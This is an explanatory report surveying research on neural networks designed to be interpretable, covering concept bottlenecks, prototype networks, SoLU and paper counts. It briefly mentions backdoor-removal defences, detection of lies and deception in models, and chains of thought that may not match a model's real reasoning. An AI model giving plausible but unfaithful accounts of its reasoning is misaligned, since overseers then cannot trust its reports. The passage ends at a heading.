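# How much research effort has gone into training neural networks to be interpretable by design

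## What counts as training a network to be interpretable by design?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Some of the numbers in those steps, called weights, stay fixed once training ends; a large language model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for a particular input. Engineers choose the arrangement of the steps (the architecture) and a training objective, which is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, such as how often it names the wrong bird. Training then sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that lowers that number.

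Training usually produces a network that works, but usually nobody can explain how it works. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, attribute this to how training updates the weights. An error signal runs backward through the network and changes its internals only in directions that reduce the error. The objective contains no term for readability, so if two internal arrangements reduce the error equally well, nothing in training favours the more readable one. For example, one arrangement might keep beak shape in a single place, while another spreads it over a thousand activations along with the colour of the sky.

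Training may even favour neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation, given in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons (the units that each hold one activation), and since most features rarely occur together, it can store several of them in overlapping form with little loss. A single neuron then responds to more than one feature. The evidence the essay cites comes from deliberately tiny "toy" networks, and Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, still regarded how and why such neurons form as an open question.

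### Explaining afterwards, or building for it

Suppose someone wants to know why an image classifier labelled a photograph "bird". A post-hoc method examines the trained classifier without changing it. An analyst computes, for each pixel, how much a slight change would affect the "bird" score, and overlays the results on the photograph as a heat map. If the wing is highlighted, the analyst concludes that it mattered.

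The other route changes the classifier before training begins. A layer with just two neurons is added, one trained to detect "has wings" and the other "has a beak", and the final answer depends only on these two neurons. An aeroplane scores high on wings and low on beak, so the classifier answers "not a bird", and a person can see why from the two scores. Someone who spots a mistake in the "has a beak" score can overwrite it and see the answer change. This design is called a concept bottleneck, and it is one of several with the same aim.

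Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the real version, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape and 200 bird species to tell apart. Write x for a photograph, c for its true attributes and y for its true species. One part of the network, g, maps the photograph to attributes, and another, f, maps attributes to a species. An ordinary classifier minimises only the species error. Koh and colleagues' "joint" version minimises, over all the training photographs,

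species error of f(g(x)) against y + λ × attribute error of g(x) against c

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the attributes count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ordinary objective returns. For the birds they settled on λ = 0.01, the value that gave the best species accuracy while attribute accuracy stayed high. Both of the available levers are visible in this example: the narrow layer is a change of architecture, and the added term is a change of objective.

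*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for telling the two routes apart. A method is intrinsic if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. The beak neuron passes this test, but the heat map doesn't, because deleting it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

Researchers use "intrinsic", "inherent", "ante-hoc", "white-box" and "interpretable by design" to mean roughly the same thing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, complain that the field has never standardised its terms. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, would keep "inherently interpretable" for models that are readable because they are simple, such as linear equations and small decision trees. They would call a concept bottleneck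 only ante-hoc, because its builders had to intervene to make it explainable.

### Three circles

Any count of effort depends heavily on where one draws the line, and there are three defensible places to draw it.

The narrow definition covers work in which researchers choose a network's architecture or training objective so that people can understand its internals. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) describes the same two options, with constraints either put into the optimisation problem or compiled into the architecture. Surveys often classify work by structure alone, regardless of its purpose. Gao and colleagues include mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised sub-networks, but acknowledge that most of these are built to scale models more efficiently and that their routing serves load balancing. They also include gated layers, which let a network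 suppress some of its activations for a given input. Räuker and colleagues classify continual learning (training a network on new tasks without losing old ones) as an intrinsic method, but note that researchers in that field have not emphasised interpretation. Work of these kinds meets the narrow definition only if the researchers wanted to make the network's internals understandable, as some builders of mixture-of-experts models do.

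Simple equations and decision trees are also excluded, since they are not neural networks. Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that breaks another network's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. It is usually applied after the main network has been trained. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes training the two together and penalising the main network when its activations are hard to break into such features. This work meets the narrow definition because the training objective rewards a readable structure.

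The middle circle adds the use of interpretability tools to steer otherwise ordinary training. Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, minimise

R(θ) + λ ω(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, R is the task objective, and ω measures, through the network's internals, how far it relies on or expresses some unwanted concept. Their example is a program that screens résumés. It may detect an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it.

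The formula has the same form as the concept bottleneck's, but the extra term has a different purpose. The bottleneck's term is meant to make the network's internals readable. Fel and colleagues' term requires a concept that can already be read, typically with a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as its input), and uses that reading to change the network's behaviour. This need not make the network easier to understand, and it can make it harder, because training against a probe sometimes moves the concept to where that probe no longer detects it. In most of the settings that Fel and colleagues examined, a newly trained probe found the concept again.

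Several other works belong in this circle. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses probes, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features in post-training, the later stage that shapes a language model's behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists training decisions among the uses of interpretability findings, such as a defence that disturbs a model's internal representations during training to remove hidden backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, which studies how internal mechanisms form during training, partly so that developers can intervene before bad behaviour appears. Only the intervention counts as steering, because watching a training run is closer to post-hoc analysis repeated at many points in time.

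The broad definition also includes efforts to keep a model's written reasoning legible. Many language models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers can choose training methods that keep this text readable. The case for counting this work is weak, and rests on the fact that the training choice is made for the sake of human understanding. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, class chain of thought as a post-hoc method, arguing that nothing in training ties the text to the computation behind the answer. A model can write a sensible-looking chain and reach its answer for different reasons. The weights and activations also remain as hard to read as before, so a total that includes this work measures something other than progress on readable networks.

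### The label is a claim

Even under the narrow definition, a network designed to be understood may not be understandable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a method's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words over others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which matches what the model did. A design can easily produce plausible explanations that aren't faithful, and asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only plausibility.

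Concept bottlenecks show how the claim fails in practice. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested a version that grades arthritis from knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts. The researchers let only one concept through at a time and compared the result with a predictor given that concept's true value. With the seventh concept, the predictor's error was 0.80 and the jointly trained bottleneck's was 0.47, close to the 0.42 that the bottleneck reached with all ten. A neuron that carried only its named concept should not beat the concept's true value by that much, so it must have been carrying other information about the grade. When the researchers trained the two halves of the network separately, the error was 0.79 and the problem largely went away. They also drew heat maps for the bird model and found that "wing pattern" responded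 to the whole bird. This is weaker evidence because, as they concede, heat maps may be a poor tool for this.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example of such leakage, in which a model's "young" concept also encodes the name of a basketball team because the team helps predict "male". People miss this kind of leakage because it does not lower accuracy.

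The most damaging test is probably in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026). Many recent bottlenecks, including influential ones labelled interpretable by design, compute the concepts with one linear step and the answer with another. Two linear steps in a row amount to a single linear step, so the concept layer between them constrains almost nothing. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a benchmark of 100 categories. Adding a non-linear step before the concept layer makes accuracy depend on the concepts again.

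Other designs have similar problems. Räuker and colleagues cite two studies in which sparsity (having most weights or activations equal zero) simplified the connections inside a network without making its individual neurons easier to interpret. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that often only part of a "white-box" model is transparent. For example, a question-answering network may output a readable plan of the steps it will take, while how it produces the plan remains opaque.

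What would verification look like? Gao and colleagues say that the field has no widely accepted definition or metric. The most explicit proposal comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models of this kind and so has a stake in the answer. They set five conditions:

- the readable variables take part in producing the output;
- the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on those variables;
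- the intervention resembles states that the model met in training;
- the human description of each variable is accurate;
- the readable variables together account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

The leaky "young" neuron could meet the first three criteria but would fail the fourth. Guide Labs adds that a model can meet all five criteria without being understandable as a whole, because the guarantee covers particular questions about an output and leaves most of the neurons unexplained. It seems right to read "interpretable by design" in this limited sense generally, which also means that a tally of effort includes failed attempts.

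### Four measures of effort

We can conclude little from the small number of known methods if few people have looked for them, but much more if thousands have. The question of which is true goes back to an exchange in 2020, and answering it requires an estimate of how much research has been done.

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public and searchable, and they show how much academic attention a topic gets. But researchers don't use consistent terms, so a keyword search misses relevant papers and includes others that only borrow the word "interpretable". It also misses unpublished company research. A count of papers also gives equal weight to very different amounts of work. Margeloiu and colleagues' study is a few pages on small image models, while Guide Labs' is a long technical report by nine people who trained a language model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of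 words). Margeloiu and colleagues' study is also mainly a critique that relies on post-hoc tools, so it is debatable whether to count it as by-design or post-hoc work.

Counting people is a more direct way to measure who has worked on the problem. These counts usually rely on author lists, which give equal weight to someone who spent two years on a method and someone who ran a single experiment. Researchers also move between building interpretable networks and analysing already trained ones, sometimes within one project. Full-time equivalents would be a better unit, but hardly anyone publishes them, so anyone making an estimate has to guess what fraction of each person's time went to this work.

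Measuring effort in money puts salaries and equipment on one scale and allows a comparison with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems perform better. But budgets seldom separate the two routes, because a grant for "interpretability" can pay for either. The capital a start-up has raised also differs from what it has spent on research, and a sum that supports several doctoral students may pay for only one engineer at a large AI company. Adding spending and computing power together would count hardware costs twice.

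Computing power, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), shows whether anyone has tried a method at a serious scale. It is a poor measure of theory and small experiments, which need very little of it and may be where a good idea starts. It is also hard to decide how much of a training run to attribute to interpretability. In Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, the concept module holds 4% of the parameters, and much of the training run went into learning language, as it would have in any model. Counting the whole run gives an upper bound, while counting only the extra computation for the readable parts gives a far smaller figure. Classification errors also distort a total of computing power more than a count of papers. If mixture-of-experts models and gated layers counted as interpretable by design, the total would include a large share of the biggest recent training runs, although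 their developers chose those components for performance.

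## Which methods have been tried, and how far was each taken?

Researchers have tried more than a dozen ways of building a network that people can read, many of them on image classifiers and tables of data before anyone applied them to language models. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort these designs into five families according to the explanation that comes with the network's answer:

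- attribution-based networks compute how much each part of the input contributed;
- function-based networks consist of components simple enough to plot or write down;
- concept-based networks base the answer on variables that stand for human concepts;
- prototype-based networks compare the input with representative examples learned in training;
- rule-based networks build logical rules into the architecture.

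### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. When it classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, it can show the stored head and wing bars that the bird matched.

The comparison happens near the end of an otherwise ordinary image network. That network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one patch of the picture. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype it finds the patch at the smallest squared distance d and computes a similarity score

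log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant, so a near-perfect match scores high. A final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up for each species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing.

So far a prototype is only a list of numbers, which need not correspond to anything a person could look at. The training procedure takes care of that. Its first stage minimises

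classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the average squared distance between a training photograph's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, measured to the nearest prototype of any other species, so lowering it pushes those prototypes away. The procedure then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can inspect it as a picture. The last stage adjusts only the final layer and drives the weights from other species' prototypes towards zero, so the classifier relies less on reasoning by elimination ("it isn't a crow, so it may be a sparrow").

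Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard image networks and compared each with the ordinary version. On photographs cropped to the bird, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5, when ResNet-152 fell from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, similar to some of the best classifiers of the time, but gave a person three times as many prototypes to look through.

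Other groups have kept working on prototype models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of the wider field, already described extensions. *Tell me why* (2025) put prototypes on top of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, image networks that other teams had already trained on general pictures, and left DINOv2 frozen. The result was more accurate than earlier prototype models on the standard bird and car photographs. On cars, it also beat a plain linear classifier that used the same DINOv2 network.

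Chen and colleagues showed examples of good prototypes but didn't measure the prototypes' overall quality. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) measured it and found that the original ProtoPNet's prototypes have poor diversity, with most of them matching the same part of the bird. If so, the ten prototypes for a species may provide little more than one reason for classifying a bird as that species.

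### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottlenecks were in use before they had that name. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through named attributes, and that ordinary neural networks soon surpassed in accuracy. Their 2020 paper added a method for converting any network, which is to resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and then train with the two-part objective given earlier (task error plus λ times concept error). *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still uses that objective.

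The reported loss of accuracy depends on the task and on which network the bottleneck is compared with. On birds, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of photographs and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9%, but the bottleneck had learned from 112 attribute labels that the ordinary network never received. The fairer comparison seems to be with a third network, which they trained to predict those attributes as a side task but whose classification did not have to depend on the predictions. It misclassified 16.2%, which is 3.7 percentage points less than the bottleneck. On knee X-rays the bottleneck lost no accuracy. Its error in grading arthritis was 0.418, against 0.441 for the ordinary network and 0.425 for the network with the side task.

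Koh and colleagues also tried training the two halves separately, with the half that names the species learning from true attributes, and the error on birds rose to 24.0%. Margeloiu and colleagues later found little leakage on the X-ray task when the halves were trained separately, which suggests that separate training made the bottleneck for birds more trustworthy but less accurate.

Despite its drawbacks, the bottleneck predicted the birds' attributes more accurately than a probe reading the same attributes from the ordinary network, with an error rate of 3.1% compared with 9.3%. So on this task at least, analysing the finished network was a poor substitute for building the concepts in.

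Most later work tries to loosen the bottleneck or avoid the labelling. Gao and colleagues describe concept embedding models (2022), which give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single number, and hybrid models, which let some information reach the answer without passing through the concepts. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes "label-free" versions that use a language model to propose the concepts, so nobody has to annotate thousands of photographs by hand.

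### Self-explaining and additive networks

A linear model is easy to read because each feature has a fixed coefficient that states how much it counts. Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept this form but let a neural network compute new coefficients for every input. In Ji and colleagues' notation, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) xᵢ + φ₀

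where the xᵢ are the features, the αᵢ(x) are their coefficients for this particular input, and φ₀ is a constant.

This form alone doesn't make a network interpretable, because any function g of a single feature x equals (g(x)/x) × x, and the coefficient g(x)/x is as obscure as g. A self-explaining network must therefore also keep each coefficient roughly equal to the gradient, which is how much the output changes when that feature changes slightly. With one feature, the gradient of α(x)x is α(x) + xα′(x). This is close to α(x) only if xα′(x) is close to zero, so the coefficient must stay nearly constant around the input. Near that input, the network then behaves like the linear model that a person reads from the coefficients.

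Ji and colleagues call this a pioneering study and list several kinds of successor. Some, such as B-cos networks (2022), replace the gradient condition with a restriction on the architecture. Many others are neural additive models, of which the survey lists thirteen variants. These suit tables of data, such as hospital records with one column per measurement. The model computes

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

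where each fᵢ is a small network that sees a single column. An analyst can plot every fᵢ and see, for instance, how predicted risk rises with age. The price is that the model cannot represent a drug that is dangerous only for old people, because no fᵢ sees both columns. Adding a term for each pair of columns fixes that case but makes the model much larger, since fifty columns form 1,225 pairs.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks extend the idea of plottable curves by putting a learnable curve on every connection. Researchers can sometimes simplify a trained one into a short formula. But Gao and colleagues cite Hou and co-authors (2025), who found that as these networks grow, they often need much more computation, train unstably and perform worse than ordinary networks.

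Rules are hard to train because training adjusts weights gradually, while a rule such as "refuse the loan if income is low and debt is high" switches abruptly between true and false. Ji and colleagues note that ordinary decision trees cannot be trained this way, so a rule-based network needs a smoothed version of its rules.

### Five ways to make a language model readable

Language models are far larger than the image networks above, and nobody has a list of attributes that covers everything people write about, though 112 may be enough for birds. Gao and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to late 2025, group attempts to make language models interpretable by design under five principles. These only partly match the five families for image and tabular models. For example, Gao and colleagues file B-cos networks under "functional transparency", while Ji and colleagues treat them as an attribution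 method, so tallies from the two surveys can't be added together.

Functional transparency means building the model from operations whose mathematical meaning is clear. In an ordinary layer, a neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and sums the results, which gives |w| |x| c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. A B-cos neuron keeps w at length 1 and computes

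|x| × |c|ᴮ × sign(c)

With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, but a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. The neuron can therefore respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, and training tends to align them with patterns in the data. The formula also equals the ordinary weighted sum multiplied by |c|ᴮ⁻¹, where c is the cosine. For any one input, each layer therefore only rescales a weighted sum, so a stack of these layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum whose coefficients serve as the explanation.

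B-cos language models (2025) are made by swapping these operations into an ordinary, already trained language model and training it a little further, which avoids training from scratch. Gao and colleagues list reduced expressive power and less efficient training among the drawbacks of functional transparency in general.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduced CB-LLM, which classifies and generates text through a layer of named concepts. An earlier concept bottleneck model for text needed several GPT-4 queries per passage, which limited it to 250 samples per dataset. CB-LLM avoids those queries and, according to its developers, classifies as accurately as an ordinary model without the concept layer.

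A fixed set of concepts can't represent everything a sentence needs, so CB-LLM also has an unlabelled side pathway. Its developers train that pathway adversarially, with a second objective that penalises it whenever concept information can be recovered from it. *Concept Layers* argues that CB-LLM still relies on an outside language model to propose concepts, is specific to one task and places its bottleneck only in the last layer. Guide Labs later built a larger model of this kind, with 8 billion parameters and its own concept module.

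A model with codebook features learns a dictionary of vectors (lists of numbers) and must express each internal state as a sum of a few entries. The entries aren't named in advance, so people work out afterwards what they stand for. Gao and colleagues say the results come from relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks, and that nobody knows how the method behaves at larger scale.

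Under representational decomposability, designers keep different meanings apart inside the model. The Backpack language model (2023) gives every word in its vocabulary a fixed set of sense vectors. "Bank", for example, might have one vector for rivers and another for money. The model predicts the next word from

y = Unembed(Σᵢ αᵢ(x) vᵢ)

where the vᵢ are the sense vectors of the words so far, the αᵢ(x) are non-negative weights that depend on the context, and "Unembed" converts the sum into a score for each possible next word. Because the senses only add up, a person can read off what each one contributes to the prediction, and can edit one sense of "bank" without retraining the model. How the model arrives at the weights αᵢ stays opaque, however. Gao and colleagues add that fixed senses may be too rigid when meanings combine in ways other than addition. Other work extended the design to Chinese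 characters in 2023 and used sense vectors for editing models in 2024.

CoCoMix (2025) takes its concepts from a post-hoc tool, a sparse autoencoder that extracts features from a language model. A new model then learns to predict those features as well as the next word, and mixes the predicted features into its internal states. How well the design works therefore depends on the quality of the autoencoder's features.

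Explicit modularisation splits the model into parts with separate jobs. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the experts don't necessarily correspond to subjects a person would recognise. MONET (2024) uses so many experts that each could in principle handle a single feature. Storing each expert separately would take far too much memory, so MONET assembles them from shared pieces. For example, if every expert combines one piece from each of two sets of 500, the model has 250,000 experts but stores only 1,000 pieces.

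MxD (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different factorisation. MoE-X (2025) uses larger experts and forces most of their activations to zero. Other groups change the router, which assigns each input to experts. Apollo-MoE (2025), for instance, organises its experts by language family. Gao and colleagues warn that more experts make training more sensitive to uneven routing, where some experts receive too few inputs.

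The remaining principle, latent sparsity induction, keeps most of the standard architecture but pushes the model to use fewer weights or fewer activations at a time. Leo Gao and co-authors (2025) trained transformers with sparse weights. One company had tried sparse activations in 2022, at a much larger scale.

### SoLU, a company's attempt

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which carry information between word positions, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers at Anthropic had made progress in explaining the attention layers but could not explain the MLP layers, because many neurons there responded to several unrelated things.

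Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to fix this by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's raw input into its activation. They replaced the usual one with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of raw values across the layer, and softmax converts it into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to exp(xᵢ). A value much larger than the others gets nearly the whole share. Multiplying each value by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that occupies one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter, so training should favour giving each feature its own neuron.

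SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by following SoLU directly with a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard spread. The models then matched ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

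Elhage and colleagues measured readability in models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. At each size they drew 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model. The evaluators were coauthors who did not know which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

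In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%, but in the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons on each side of the comparison, that smaller rise is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit faded. They suggested that neurons in a larger model may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or that depth itself changes what SoLU does.

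The LayerNorm helped, but it also created a problem. SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can scale them back up before the next layer uses them. To check this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted around a thousand text examples by hand. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large. So SoLU probably made some features easier to see and others harder, and someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer.

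Anthropic later added a caveat to the paper that also weakens the headline result. The evaluators saw only the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly. After further experiments, the researchers came to believe that a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when it fires strongly but still respond to a mixture of things when it fires more weakly, especially if the model's design favors strong activations that have a single meaning.

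Concept bottlenecks show a similar trade-off. Koh and colleagues' separately trained bottleneck made more errors on birds than the joint version, which can pass extra information through its concept neurons. Hybrid bottlenecks such as CB-LLM recover performance through a side pathway. In all of these cases, the version that kept its performance let some information bypass the readable units. A small reported loss in performance may therefore mean only that the constraint was loose, and it is not very informative unless the researchers also measured how much of the computation still goes through the readable part.

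### Why Anthropic stopped

After SoLU, Anthropic spent a significant amount of time on architectures without superposition, according to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The team had expected such models to perform badly but to be useful for research. Some of the models could activate only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition completely. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things, and the team concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable".

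Their explanation uses a toy model with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training produces it even without superposition.

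The calculation is correct, but it assumes that there are fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, the toy model can assign one to each feature and bring the loss to zero. MONET's enormous number of experts is in effect an attempt to create that situation. The calculation also assumes that prediction error is the only term in the objective, whereas a concept bottleneck adds a second term that penalises a neuron for mixing meanings. Bricken and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that sparse activations are not a complete solution for language models trained in the usual way, but they don't rule out the other designs in this inventory.

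Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a finished model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. About fifteen months earlier, Anthropic had published a by-design method tested on a 50-billion-parameter model. It had now moved to a post-hoc method and gone back to the smallest model it could not yet explain.

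### How far each line got

The table covers the main lines of work. Researchers have tested most readable language models at a scale that Gao and colleagues call "small or moderate."

| Method | Year | Type of institution | Largest model | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2018 | University | ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 image networks; later OpenCLIP | New versions still appearing in 2025 |
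| Self-explaining networks | 2018 | University | Pretrained language models, through the B-cos variant | B-cos networks (2022), B-cos language models (2025) |
| Concept bottleneck models | 2020 | University and company | Inception-v3 image network at first; 8 billion parameters at Guide Labs | Many variants, and a move to language models |
| SoLU | 2022 | Company | 50 billion parameters | Anthropic switched to sparse autoencoders by 2023 |
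| Backpack | 2023 | University | Small or moderate | Chinese version (2023), model editing (2024) |
| MONET | 2024 | University | Small or moderate | MxD (2025) pursues the same goal |

Few methods have received both long-term research and tests on large models. Researchers have worked on prototype networks and concept bottlenecks for years, but for most of that time they used image networks with tens of millions of parameters and photographs of birds and cars. SoLU was tried on a model hundreds of times larger, but its developers abandoned the approach soon afterwards. Guide Labs' model is the main exception, since it applies an idea with a long academic history to a model with billions of parameters.

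A model's size also overstates how much of it researchers have made interpretable. *Tell me why* adds prototypes to a network but leaves the network itself as opaque as before. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from image embeddings, which are numerical summaries that another network produces. Guide Labs' concept module is likewise a small part of its model. SoLU changed every MLP layer, but more than half of the neurons in its largest model remained unexplained, even by the evaluators' lenient standard.

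## How many papers are about it?

There seems to be no published count of papers on networks that are interpretable by design, but two counts of related work support a rough estimate. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) classifies every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019, but doesn't separate by-design from post-hoc work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) does separate them, but only covers papers up to 2020. Together, the two counts suggest that the three conferences accepted somewhere between 80 and 560 by-design papers from 2019 to 2026, or at most about 1% of all the papers they accepted.

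### Three conferences since 2019

The conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so their programmes are a fair picture of what academic reviewers consider good machine-learning research. The researchers behind the 2026 classification gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the title and abstract of all 55,794 accepted papers. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

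- AI safety, which here means work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend);
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. It labelled 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2% of accepted papers. Interpretability was the largest subdomain with 657 papers, ahead of alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) with 298. The 657 work out to 28% of the safety papers and about 1.2% of all accepted papers.

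| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

At least 543 of the 657 interpretability papers date from 2023 or later, since only 114 safety papers of any kind were published from 2019 to 2022. In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest subdomain.

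Some of the growth may reflect a change in vocabulary. The language model was given only titles and abstracts, and a researcher who would have written about explaining a classifier in 2019 might now present similar work as a contribution to AI safety. Nauta and colleagues' sample contains just eight papers from 2014 and 2015. They suggest that the topic may have been less popular then, or that researchers may not yet have used the words "interpretability" and "explainable AI".

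### Why 657 is the wrong number

None of the labels the researchers describe, including the 17 subdomains, separates papers that train networks to be interpretable from papers that analyze networks that are already trained. Both kinds would go under interpretability. The researchers have released their prompts, their data files and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone could sort the 657 papers by hand.

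Most of the 657 papers are probably post-hoc. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a catalogue of safety research, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, which means splitting a trained model into components and working out what each computes. It lists another 9 on extracting knowledge from a model's activations and 11 on detecting lies and deception. All three kinds of work analyse models that already exist. The hand-compiled catalogue is not a random sample of conference papers, so these figures can't be turned into a percentage, but they do show where self-described safety researchers have focused.

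The second limit matters more for this question. Explainable AI (XAI) is the older academic field that produces explanations of model decisions, either by design or post hoc, and the classification separates it from safety. A paper on a new prototype network for bird photographs, whose abstract never mentions advanced AI, would probably be classed as XAI. So the 657 papers leave out much of the by-design work described in the previous section but include a lot of post-hoc work on language models. The researchers call the boundary between safety and XAI "inherently fuzzy" and revised the prompt several times to make the classification fair by their own criteria.

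The 2026 classification evidently didn't count most XAI papers from 2019 and 2020 as safety. It labelled only 35 papers from those years as safety, on all subjects together. At the same three conferences, Nauta and colleagues found 119 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining models: 66 at NeurIPS, 35 at ICML and 18 at ICLR. The periods don't match exactly, but they report a large jump at NeurIPS in 2020 and steep growth at ICML, so a good part of the 119 must come from the last two years.

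Counting only conference papers also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the researchers describe as a large part of safety work. For example, Anthropic published its papers on SoLU and sparse autoencoders on its own website. *The Guardrail*, another tracker that uses a language model to tag papers, collects new preprints every day and could eventually fill part of this gap. However, it covers conference papers only from 2025.

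### The last time anyone counted both routes

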